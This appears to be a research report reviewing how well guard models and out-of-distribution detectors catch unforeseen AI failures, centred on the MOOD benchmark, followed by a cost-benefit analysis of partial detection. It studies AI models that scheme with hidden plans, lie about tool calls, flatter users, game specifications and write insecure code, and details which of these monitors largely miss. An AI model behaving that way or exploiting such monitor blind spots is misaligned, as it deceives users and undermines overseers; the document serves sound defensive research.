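Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on only the safe training conversations, so it should predict other kinds of conversation less well and give them higher perplexity. If the model gives every token a probability of one in twenty, for example, the perplexity is 20. But perplexity is a likelihood score, so it can miss unfamiliar text that is easy to predict, just as image models can give unfamiliar images a high likelihood.

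Perplexity also averages over the whole conversation. Suppose each token in an ordinary conversation has a negative log-probability of 1, which gives a perplexity of 2.7. If 10 tokens out of 500 have a value of 6 instead, as they might when an assistant lies in one short sentence, perplexity rises only to 3.0. If half the tokens have a value of 2, as they might in a reply full of flattery, it rises to 4.5.

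The researchers computed the Mahalanobis distance from the safe training conversations, using the features in the guard model's last layer at the final token.

The prompted scores came from language models trained to follow general instructions, without any special safety data. Each model was given a set of written principles and asked to rate from 0 to 100 how well a conversation complied with them. In a second prompt, it was asked how certain it was of its rating.

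The guard model's score $g(x)$ and the OOD score $d(x)$ use very different scales, so the researchers gave the OOD score a weight $\lambda$ before adding the two:

$$s(x) = g(x) + \lambda\, d(x)$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives the OOD detector more influence. They chose the largest value that did not lower the guard model's detection rate for *familiar* failures at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This method requires no OOD data. When they used perplexity and the Mahalanobis distance together, they normalised the two scores and then averaged them.

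### What the monitors catch at a false-alarm rate of 1%

These are the detection rates with Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, as the base:

| | Guard model | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
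| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average without familiar failures | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published averages are 38.8% for the guard model and 45.7% for the best combination, but they include the familiar failures as an eighth group. For the seven groups of unforeseen failures alone, the averages are lower, at 31.3% and 39.2%, although the gain from OOD detection is slightly larger, at 7.9 percentage points instead of 6.9.

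Neither average describes any one kind of failure well. The best combination catches between 51% and 90% of the failures in each of four kinds, but less than 3% in each of the other three. The guard model had learned to treat tool calls as safe because they always succeeded in its training data. Perplexity did not help detect lies about tool calls, since such a lie usually affects only a few tokens.

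Feng and colleagues plotted the features of a larger guard model in two dimensions to see where the Mahalanobis distance helps. Familiar conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies also lay roughly along this line, and the distance brought only modest relative gains for them. Insecure code and tool deception lay far from the line and had the largest relative gains, but their detection rates started near zero. For insecure code, the model's detection rate rose from 0.0% to 3.2%.

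The ensemble did slightly worse than a single guard model, with a published average of 37.1%, because its members all started from the same pretrained model and gave highly correlated scores.

The prompted rating of compliance averaged only 18.2%. The model sometimes gave safe conversations very poor ratings, so the threshold had to be extreme to keep false alarms at 1%. With the other five base models, this score caught nothing. A coarse scale can easily cause this, because if more than 1% of safe conversations get the worst rating, no threshold can flag any failure and stay within the limit. Adding the model's stated uncertainty to the guard model's score raised the average to 41.2%.

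The Mahalanobis result depends on where the features come from. Feng and colleagues tried five other versions, which used the original pretrained model or combined the features of all tokens. These raised the guard model's average by only 0.5 to 1.8 points, compared with 6.0 for the version they chose, which uses the final token. They had reason to expect the final token to work best, since the guard model bases its classification on it, but the comparison they report uses the OOD test sets, so the gain with Gemma 2 9B may be slightly overstated. The chosen version also improved the guard model with all five other base models, by 2.6 to 7.6 points.

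### Stricter and looser thresholds

The benefit of OOD detection varies a lot with the false-alarm rate. These are the published averages for the same model, which include familiar failures:

| False-alarm rate | Guard model | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33.7% | 36.0% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 1%, main table | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| 1%, appendix | 38.8% | 43.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% |
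| 2% | 44.1% | 48.2% | 56.3% | 50.2% |

The largest gain over the guard model is 2.3 points at a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and 12.2 points at 2%. At 2%, the Mahalanobis distance does better alone than combined with perplexity. A 0.5% rate means only about 11 false alarms in the 2,160 safe conversations, so gains of one or two points at that rate could easily be due to chance.

The main table and the appendix give different figures for two of the combinations at 1%, and Feng and colleagues do not explain why. The project's website, *MOOD Bench Leaderboard*, gives a third set of figures, with averages of 46.7% for the Mahalanobis combination and 46.5% for the combination with both detectors. Most of the difference between the website and the main table comes from missing tools, where the Mahalanobis combination scores 17.4% on the website and 2.7% in the main table. This report uses the main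 table's figures unless stated otherwise, but none of these figures shows which of the two combinations is better.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

An OOD detector should also react to harmless but unusual conversations. To test this, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and kept the thresholds that gave a 1% false-alarm rate on familiar conversations. The guard model alone flagged none of the translations. Adding perplexity raised the share flagged to 10.9%, adding the Mahalanobis distance instead raised it to 98.4%, and adding both raised it to 97.8%.

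The same Mahalanobis combination flagged only 1.8% of the insecure code. A change of language affected its score far more than a security vulnerability did, although a developer would care more about the vulnerability.

When the researchers added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data that define the Mahalanobis distance, false alarms on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, while the average detection rate stayed at 44.8%. They conclude that developers can easily remove such false alarms after checking that the conversations are harmless.

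That is encouraging for a large, recognisable group such as speakers of one language. It is less clear how well the correction would work for many small groups, since someone would have to notice and review each one. Even after the correction, Swahili speakers would set off false alarms more than seven times as often as other users. Feng and colleagues did not test harmful conversations in Swahili, which might become harder to detect once the detector treats the language as familiar.

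### Larger models and more varied training data

Feng and colleagues repeated the main experiment with three sizes of Gemma 2 and three of Qwen2.5, a model family from Alibaba. These are again the published averages at a false-alarm rate of 1%:

| Base model | Guard model | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 34.6% | 32.9% | 34.8% |
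| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 40.6% | 43.0% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 32.1% | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 35.4% | 38.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 41.4% | 43.6% | 43.5% |

With Qwen2.5, the smallest guard model with both detectors slightly outperforms the largest guard model alone, which has about 20 times as many parameters. Feng and colleagues emphasize this result, but it does not hold for Gemma, where the 2B model with both detectors averages 34.8% and the 27B guard model alone averages 40.4%.

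The combinations also got worse between Gemma 9B and 27B. Feng and colleagues suspect that the 27B model was poorly trained, because they used the same training settings for every size. However, the 27B guard model was better than the 9B one, so poor training probably isn't the cause. Adding perplexity to the 27B guard model changed almost nothing on familiar or unfamiliar failures, which suggests that the rule for choosing $\lambda$ gave perplexity hardly any weight. A rule that allows no loss on familiar failures can exclude a detector that would have helped with unfamiliar ones.

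Larger models helped less in other tests. *AgentHazard* (2026) splits harmful computer tasks into steps that each look harmless. Given all the steps together, three versions of the guard model Qwen3Guard, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, flagged between 15.3% and 16.6% of the tasks. The best guard model, Llama Guard 3, flagged 27.0%. According to the paper, the cause may be the training data rather than the size of the models. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), classifiers with 4 million and 8 billion parameters both did very badly at recognising harmful advice, partly because they labelled it as a different kind of harm.

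Guard models in real use learn from many more kinds of failure than MOOD's training set contains. To find out whether variety would solve the problem, Feng and colleagues trained guard models on the original data plus six of the seven unfamiliar kinds, then tested each on the seventh. With Gemma 2 9B, this often helped more than adding OOD detectors did:

| Failure left out | Original guard | Original guard + both detectors | Guard trained on the other six kinds |
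|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 2.2% | 40.7% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.7% | 30.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% | 61.2% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Average | 31.3% | 39.2% | 51.8% |

Part of the gain comes from similarities between the test sets. Examples of one kind of tool deception, for instance, help a guard model recognise the other. To allow for this, Feng and colleagues also trained six guard models, each with one extra kind of failure in its training data, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. A single model trained on all six kinds did clearly better than the six combined on scheming (81.6% against 58.4%) and hidden tool use (40.7% against 23.5%), but about the same or worse on the rest. They conclude that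 varied data help with some failures but cannot be relied on.

The comparison puts the single model trained on varied data at a disadvantage. Each of the six models has its own false-alarm rate of 1%, so together they could flag up to 6% of safe conversations, while the single model flags 1%. Varied training may therefore be worth more than the paper concludes. Detection was still erratic. With Qwen2.5 32B, the model trained on all six other kinds of failure caught 0.5% of hidden tool use, and no base model caught more than about 10% of insecure code.

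*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a smaller kind of shift. Deception probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations, failed after trivial changes in wording, but adding four writing styles to their training data was enough to make them work on new styles.

### Whether OOD detection should be a standard component

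Feng and colleagues argue that OOD detection should be a standard part of monitoring language models. The Mahalanobis distance is a good candidate because it raised the average with all six base models, needs no examples of failure, and reuses features that the guard model already computes.

But the comparison leaves out false alarms on harmless, unfamiliar conversations. Suppose that one in a hundred of a service's harmless conversations is as unfamiliar as the Swahili ones were. A guard model with both detectors would flag 97.8% of those and 1% of the rest, for an overall false-alarm rate of about 2%. At that rate, the guard model alone has a published average of 44.1%, compared with 45.7% for the combination, so most of the benefit would disappear.

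Perplexity does better in this calculation because Swahili affected it much less. Its overall false-alarm rate would be about 1.1%, and it would keep nearly all of its advantage over the guard model. But it requires a second language model, and it added almost nothing on Gemma 27B.

These results are a good reason to test an OOD detector alongside a guard model on a sample of the service's own harmless conversations, but they do not show that every service should have one. The decision also depends on which failures a developer fears most, since the best combination missed more than 97% of the tool deception and insecure code. Feng and colleagues' data suggest that training the guard model on a wider range of examples would catch more tool deception than adding a detector, and that neither approach catches much insecure code. They did not test the two approaches together.

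### Anomalies in how a model reaches its answer

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to detect when a model produces an answer for an unusual reason, by looking for unusual activity inside the model. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested it on models with a known quirk. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob.

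The main detectors learned only from easy questions with Alice-like names. They then had to flag questions with Bob-like names in a test set of harder questions, which used new names from both groups. The normal questions, those with Alice-like names, were also unfamiliar, so a detector that flagged everything new would fail. In MOOD, only the Swahili test requires detectors to avoid flagging everything new.

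With the Mahalanobis distance, the average AUROC was 81.6% for Mistral and 74.1% for Llama. Detectors that could also use the unlabelled test questions did better, with averages of up to 93.6% for Mistral and 79.1% for Llama. But the averages conceal large differences between tasks. On arithmetic, the best detectors were almost perfect. On questions about city populations and the sentiment of a text, the average over all the detectors for Llama was 49.4% and 52.8%, about the same as guessing, even though the model had learned the faulty rules. (The population questions were an unusually hard test, because the correct answer to every normal training example was "true" and the correct answer to every normal test example was "false".)

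An earlier version of the data used only the names Alice and Bob. Detectors for Mistral did better on that version in most tasks, apparently because they could recognise the name. Test sets for language models can easily contain shortcuts like this, and a detector that relies on them may fail when a real anomaly lacks them.

Johnston and colleagues also found that most activation-based scores made nearly the same distinctions. Across tasks and layers, results from the Mahalanobis distance had a 0.97 correlation with those from a score that compares how densely training examples surround an input and its neighbours. Combining activation scores with scores based on how much parts of the network affect the answer did not help. They judge that the methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and tests. They report only AUROC, which does not measure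 how much a detector would catch at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Distance scores have since done reasonably well on AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a distance between internal activations detected failed runs with an AUROC of 78.7%, higher than a probe trained on labelled failures. The distance score needed only 64 successful runs as a reference. According to the paper, however, many of the failures were runs in which the agent handed the task to a human, so the score may mostly have detected these handovers.

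### Monitors that learn from known misbehaviour

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more common kind of monitor, a language model that reads another model's work and judges whether it misbehaved. Each of the benchmark's 1,505 pairs contains an acceptable and an unacceptable answer to the same task. The misbehaviour falls into three groups: safety violations, such as insecure code; sycophancy and bias; and specification gaming, in which a model exploits loopholes in the task instead of solving it.

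Of the 22 models tested as monitors, the best missed less than 10% of the misbehaviour and the worst about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. Much of the difference between monitors may therefore come from how readily they raise an alarm, since each gives a yes-or-no answer and nobody set its balance between misses and false alarms.

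In the test closest to MOOD, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 153,581 examples of safety violations and sycophancy, then tested how well it detected specification gaming. In coding tasks, it missed 70% of cases, up from 49% before fine-tuning. They conclude that training on known misbehaviour does not generalise reliably to more strategic kinds.

The fine-tuned monitor is better than it looks from the miss rates alone, because fine-tuning also reduced its false alarms. On those tasks, it went from catching 51% of the gaming at a false-alarm rate of 35% to catching 30% at 7%. If the scores behind the monitor's answers were normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROC would have risen from about 61% to about 75%. The monitor had become better at distinguishing gaming from honest work but much less likely to raise an alarm. It still missed most of the gaming, even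 at a false-alarm rate far above the 1% used in MOOD.

The two benchmarks took their insecure code from the same earlier collection, but detection depended heavily on whether the failure was foreseen. A version of Qwen3-4B trained on such code caught practically all of it in new examples, at a false-alarm rate of 3%. The guard model in MOOD was trained without any insecure code and did not catch any of it.

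### Later tests of guard models and probes

Ready-made guard models have a similar weakness, although it is harder to know what their training covered. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested several of them on instructions to a robot, written at different levels of explicitness. The models flagged 92% to 98% of the instructions that stated a harmful purpose outright. At the two levels where the harm was only implied, all but one model flagged no more than 2%. The exception, Llama Guard 3, flagged 6% at one level and 33% at the other.

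Recent probes have also caught much less at strict thresholds than their AUROCs suggest. A probe for falsified results in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 97.9%. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when set to flag 1%. If the scores were normally distributed, a probe with that AUROC would catch roughly 79% at the 2% setting and 71% at the 1% setting.

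Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe meant to predict whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. The probe had an AUROC of 92.2%, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Gao warns that 38 cases are fewer than the test was designed for. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced between 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data. In two other settings, probes detected about 64% and 72% of the cases they were meant to catch, at thresholds set for 5% false alarms.

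*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports more favourable findings. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, probes for falsehood flagged up to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a large prompted model did.

Benchmarks also define the same failure differently, so a detection rate for one definition is a poor guide to the rate for another. MOOD defines sycophancy by excessive flattery. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a detector on answers labelled in two other ways. Giving the detector the true answer raised its AUROC from 54.0% to 94.1% when "sycophantic" meant incorrect, but lowered it from 71.2% to 28.8% when the label meant that the model had moved towards the user's suggestion.

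Failures that a model produces on instruction may also be easier to detect than those that arise spontaneously. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a lie detector separated instructed deception from truthful answers with AUROCs between 90% and 100%, compared with 53% to 72% for spontaneous deception. MOOD's scheming conversations are similarly explicit, because the assistant writes down its hidden plan, but the best combination still missed almost half of them.

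## When a detector that misses many events is still worth running

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best combination in MOOD misses more than half of the failures in the benchmark, and if failures are rare, nearly all of its alarms are false. It may still be worth running, depending on how valuable it is to catch a failure and how much trouble a false alarm causes, which benchmarks don't measure.

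### The argument for partial detection

The argument has four premises:

- The event is rare but very costly.
- False alarms are few enough for someone to check.
- An event that the detector misses does no more harm than it would have done without a detector.
- One catch can expose a fault that would otherwise keep causing the same failure.

If all four are true, a detector can miss most events and still be much better than nothing.

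Safety researchers have stated parts of this argument, usually briefly. Feng and colleagues write that extra false alarms on harmless anomalies may be worth accepting to catch catastrophic failures, but they do not calculate how many. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, argues that nobody should deploy AI agents in high-stakes settings without being able to supervise them at least partially. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) takes a formal version from research on AI control (using models safely even if they may be working against their users). In this version, a company can tolerate a fixed number of false alarms, and the monitor should catch as much misuse as it can within that limit.

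Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier used a stricter standard, comparing detectors at the threshold where they catch 95% of anomalies. They argued that catching nearly all anomalies with few false alarms has high practical value. A detector that catches 40% of anomalies and almost never raises a false alarm could score very poorly on that measure.

### The break-even condition

Let $V$ be the value of a catch and $C$ the cost of a false alarm. As before, $\pi$ is the base rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The detector does more good than harm if its catches are worth more than its false alarms cost:

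$$\pi d V > (1-\pi) f C, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{d}{f} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{C}{V}$$

For a detector to be worth running, its detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate must exceed the product of two numbers: the odds against the event, and the harm of a false alarm divided by the benefit of a catch.

In MOOD's published results, the best combination catches an average of 45.7% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 1%, so $d/f$ is 45.7. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a failure, the odds against a failure are 9,999 to 1, and a catch must be worth more than 9,999/45.7, or about 219, false alarms. The guard model alone catches 38.8%, which raises the threshold to about 258. For unforeseen failures only, the combination averages 39.2% and the guard model 31.3%, so the thresholds are about 255 and 319.

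Erbacher assumes that one analyst can check 12 alarms an hour. At that rate, 219 false alarms take about 18 hours to check. Many companies would pay for that work to discover that their model secretly emails users' data to strangers, but few would do so to discover one flattering reply.

Whether a detector is worth running depends as much on the base rate of failures as on the detector itself. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a failure, running the detector is worthwhile when catching a failure is worth at least 22 false alarms, but at one in 100,000 a catch must be worth about 2,200. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) points out that the base rate also falls when a system watches more people while the number of real targets stays the same.

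*An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) argues that in some fields a miss does more harm as events become rarer, roughly in proportion to $1/\pi$. Its examples include defaults in high-quality loan portfolios, which draw a regulator's attention however uncommon they are. If $V$ rises this way, it cancels the growing odds against the event, and the required ratio $d/f$ hardly changes. But rarity does not make every event more harmful. An assistant's lie about a failed tool call does the same damage to the user whether such lies occur once in a thousand conversations or once in a million.

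### A detector can pass the test at the wrong threshold

The condition compares running a detector with doing nothing, and a detector can pass it although a stricter threshold would be better. These are the guard model's results at the three false-alarm rates that Feng and colleagues report, applied to one million conversations with 100 failures:

| False-alarm rate | Failures caught | False alarms | False alarms per catch | False alarms per additional catch |
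|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33.7 | 5,000 | 148 | 148 |
| 1% | 38.8 | 9,999 | 258 | 980 |
| 2% | 44.1 | 19,998 | 453 | 1,887 |

If a catch is worth 500 false alarms, the guard model is worth running at all three thresholds. It is most valuable at 0.5%, because loosening the threshold to 1% adds 980 false alarms for each additional catch. Likewise, a second detector or any other extra component is worth including only if the catches it adds outweigh the false alarms it adds.

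### Net benefit in medicine

Medical researchers have used almost the same calculation since 2006, when Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, a way to judge whether a diagnostic test is worth using. Its central measure is net benefit:

$$\text{net benefit} = \pi d - (1-\pi) f\, w$$

$w$ is the cost of an unnecessary intervention relative to the value of a correct one, so it corresponds to $C/V$. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the formula to Peirce, who assigned a profit to each true positive and a loss to each false positive. In medicine these amounts usually can't be measured, but the calculation needs only their ratio.

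Doctors can state that ratio as a threshold probability, the lowest risk at which they would act. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

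They describe a hypothetical test that catches only 40% of aggressive cancers and wrongly flags 10% of other patients, in a group where 10% have such a cancer. At the 10% threshold, its net benefit is

$$0.1 \times 0.4 - 0.9 \times 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = 0.03$$

Using the test is therefore as good as finding three cancers per 100 patients with no unnecessary biopsies. Although the test misses 60% of cancers, using it is better than doing no biopsies, which has a net benefit of zero, or doing a biopsy on everyone, which also has a net benefit of zero at this threshold.

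This would change for a patient who was much more worried about cancer than about a biopsy. At thresholds below about 7%, doing a biopsy on everyone is better than using the test, because the missed cancers outweigh the biopsies avoided. A partial detector is therefore not worth using if it raises so many false alarms that doing nothing is better, or misses so much that checking everything is better. People can't check millions of chatbot conversations by hand, so the natural comparison for a chatbot is with doing nothing. If a robot performs ten dangerous operations a day, a person may realistically be able to approve all ten.

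By net benefit, the best MOOD combination is worth running for anyone willing to read about 220 conversations to find one failure. Vickers and colleagues also recommend subtracting the burden of the test itself if it is considerable. In MOOD, it is small for the Mahalanobis distance but larger for perplexity.

*Decision curve analysis* argues against relying on AUROC for such decisions. It describes two models for predicting prostate cancer, with AUROCs of 67% and 61%. The first ranked patients better, but its predicted probabilities were somewhat inaccurate, and a doctor who acts on a stated risk needs both good ranking and accurate probabilities.

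### Blocking, stopping and reviewing

How much a false alarm matters depends on the response to it. If a person reads the conversation afterwards, a false alarm takes a few minutes of staff time. If the system blocks the reply, 219 users don't get an answer for each failure caught, and some of them will have had urgent questions. Blocking also makes a correct detection more valuable, because it prevents the harm, while a later review can only prevent a repetition.

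Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated both sides for robots. They ran simulations of two models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements, and supposed that an alarm would stop the attempt, reset the scene and start again. A correct alarm saves the time that a doomed attempt would have wasted. A false one costs a reset and a second attempt at a task that was going well. Their break-even false-alarm rate is the same condition solved for $f$:

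$$f^* = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times d \times \frac{\text{cost saved by stopping a failure early}}{\text{extra cost of a false alarm}}$$

Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would be worth running only if its false-alarm rate was no higher than 2.0% to 3.3%. Failures were common, with one of the models failing in 66 of 481 tasks. At that failure rate, the limit implies that a false alarm cost at least about five times as much as catching a failure saved. A monitor that watched for lack of progress, with its threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, raised the cost per completed task above that of never stopping the robot. The usual measures of detection and timing favoured the real monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of the 15 cost comparisons favoured them over never intervening.

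Every failure in these simulations ended in a timeout and damaged nothing, so the results do not count against partial detection in general. $V$ would be far larger if a robot might injure someone. The results do show that a detector's value depends heavily on having a useful response. When the robot could only carry on, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues judged that 14 of those 66 failures had passed through a point from which success was still likely enough. When the robot could also follow a fixed script to back off and try again, the number rose to 34. In other settings the script made things worse.

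A system can also respond to an alarm by running a second, better check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system by researchers at Anthropic in which a classifier that needs little compute screens all conversations. It passes about 10% of them to a stronger classifier, which decides whether to refuse. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because each one only uses some extra computing time. This first stage looks like the most natural place for an OOD detector, because such a detector reacts to all kinds of harmless novelty.

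But the second check must be able to recognise what the first one found. In MOOD, the guard model had learned that tool calls are safe, so it would probably clear many of the tool deceptions that an OOD detector passed to it. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) found a similar loss with security alerts. In one set of experiments, a first stage caught 53% of simulated attacks, but the language models reviewing its alerts dismissed some of the real ones, leaving only 30% to 41% of attacks detected. A better first stage gave the reviewing model fewer false alarms and more of the evidence about each attack. In one test with this improved first stage, Google's Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 13.3 to 3.3 a day without dismissing any of the 25 attacks. A smaller model, Flash-Lite, cut them only to 6.7 a day and dismissed one attack.

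### Repeated chances

The fourth premise, that one catch can expose a recurring fault, is powerful if each recurrence gives the detector a fresh chance. The probability of at least one catch in $n$ independent chances is

$$1-(1-d)^n$$

A detector that catches 45.7% of events has about a 95% chance ($1 - 0.543^5$) of catching a fault at least once in five occurrences. On average, it would first catch the fault at about the second occurrence.

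If the five failures are spread over 50,000 conversations, the monitor also raises about 500 false alarms, so finding the fault must be worth about 525 false alarms. Those false alarms may be easy to justify if the fault would otherwise have affected users for months. The calculation assumes that someone checks every alarm, recognises the failure and repairs its cause.

Its weakest assumption is independence. An average of 45.7% doesn't mean that each failure has a 45.7% chance of detection. The best combination catches some kinds almost every time and others almost never, and a recurring fault tends to produce the same kind of failure repeatedly. These are the probabilities of at least one catch, treating chances as independent only within each kind:

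| Kind of failure | One chance | Five chances | 100 chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 89.7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.0% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 59.9% | 99.0% | over 99.9% |
| Scheming | 51.4% | 97.3% | over 99.9% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.2% | 10.5% | 89% |
| Missing tools | 0.7% | 3.5% | 50% |
| Insecure code | 0.6% | 3.0% | 45% |
| Average | 39.2% | 59.0% | 84% |

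If the detector had the average 39.2% chance of catching every kind of failure, five chances would raise that to 92%. The actual average after five chances is 59%, because the detector is almost certain to catch four kinds of failure and likely to miss three. When detection rates differ between kinds of failure, calculating from the average rate always overstates the benefit of repetition, because some of the extra chances go to failures the detector would have caught anyway.

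The table's figures are probably too optimistic for the hard cases. If a model inserts the same security hole into similar programs, the detector will give them similar scores, so a hundred copies may offer little more than one chance to catch it. The poor result of MOOD's ensemble suggests that adding more monitors of the same type doesn't provide independent chances either.

### Waiting for a second alarm

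Repetition can also make alarms more reliable, if the system waits for several before acting. Suppose that one account in 10,000 is misused, that each account has five conversations, and that all five conversations on a misused account are harmful. The monitor catches 45.7% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If all chances are independent, the result depends on how many alarms an account needs before anyone looks at it:

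| Alarms needed out of five | Misused accounts caught | Harmless accounts flagged | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95% | 4.9% | 514 |
| Two | 75% | 0.1% | 13 |
| Three | 42% | 0.001% | 0.2 |

If a second alarm is required before acting, the monitor still catches three quarters of the misused accounts, and false alarms per catch fall from 514 to 13. The first row also shows how false alarms accumulate when a monitor checks repeatedly and any single alarm triggers action. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) accounts for this by defining a false alarm as a flag at any step of a safe sequence, so a monitor that checks after every sentence needs a very low false-alarm rate per sentence.

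*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studied how long to wait after an alarm before acting. The researchers argue that acting on every alarm is too expensive when attackers are rare, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. They derived the best waiting time with dynamic programming, which makes each decision in a sequence by considering its later consequences. Because the best policy is often hard to apply, they also derived a simpler, short-sighted one. In simulations, it behaved much like the best policy and did better than common alternatives, such as acting after a fixed number of alarms.

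Waiting for a second or third alarm before acting does not help if false alarms are correlated. MOOD's best combination flagged 97.8% of harmless Swahili conversations, so someone who always writes in Swahili would set off two or three alarms almost immediately. Waiting also gives a real attacker more time, and an event that happens only once will not produce a second alarm.

A similar idea works within a single reply. Cunningham and colleagues trained a classifier on a model's internal activations and averaged its output over a sliding window of tokens. Content then counts as harmful only if the signal persists, so one odd token isn't enough to flag a whole reply.

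### Objections and replies

*Averages hide blind spots.* If every failure were insecure code, which the best combination catches 0.6% of the time, a catch would have to be worth nearly 17,000 false alarms instead of 219. The reply is that a blind spot doesn't reduce the value of catching something else. A smoke alarm is worth having even though it cannot detect carbon monoxide. That is right as far as it goes, but it means that the value of the detector depends on which failures are common and costly:

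$$\sum_k \pi_k d_k V_k > (1-\pi) f C$$

where the sum runs over the kinds of failure $k$. An average that counts each kind equally can be far from this sum. A company that mainly fears tool deception and insecure code would get little from this detector.

Guérin and colleagues warn that good OOD results can give a false impression of safety. This contradicts the third premise, that a miss leaves things as they would be without a monitor. Suppose staff used to find 30% of failures through their own checks, but stop checking once they have a monitor that catches 45.7%. The share of failures caught then rises by only 15.7 percentage points, and for the monitor to be worth running, catching one failure must be worth about 640 false alarms.

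Staff should keep their other checks and not treat the absence of an alarm as evidence of safety. If one in 10,000 conversations contains a failure, the probability that an unflagged conversation contains one is still about one in 18,000. People may forget this after months without a confirmed alarm, so false reassurance is partly a management problem. It is most serious when someone uses the monitor to justify deploying a system that they would otherwise have held back. In that case, the proper comparison is between deploying with the monitor and not deploying.

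*Harmless novel inputs trigger more alarms than reviewers can check.* If false alarms lead people to ignore true ones, a risk that *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) also mentions, each false alarm does more harm as they accumulate. In the earlier example, the monitor raises about 10,045 alarms per million conversations. If staff have time to review only 2,000 of them, chosen at random, they will see about 9% of the failures instead of the 45.7% they would see by reviewing every alarm. Using a stricter threshold to stay within their capacity would be better than choosing alarms at random.

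Feng and colleagues reply that developers can add harmless anomalies to the detector's reference data. Their results show how much this can matter if we again suppose that one harmless conversation in a hundred is as unfamiliar as the Swahili ones. In a million conversations with 100 failures, adding the Mahalanobis distance to the guard model catches six more failures but raises about 9,800 more false alarms, or some 1,640 per additional catch. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the reference data reduces this to about 127 per additional catch, which is better than the guard model's own 258. Updating the reference data can therefore make the detector worth adding. This works less well if new kinds of harmless anomalies keep appearing, because each new kind brings another wave of false alarms.

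People or models that can learn what behaviour a monitor misses may shift towards that behaviour, so the detection rate after deployment may be lower than the rate measured beforehand.

### Other uses of the same review time

A detector that passes the break-even test may still be a poor use of reviewers' time. The simplest alternative is to check conversations at random, but this finds far fewer failures on average. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a failure, reading 10,045 random conversations finds about one, while reading the same number flagged by the monitor finds about 46.

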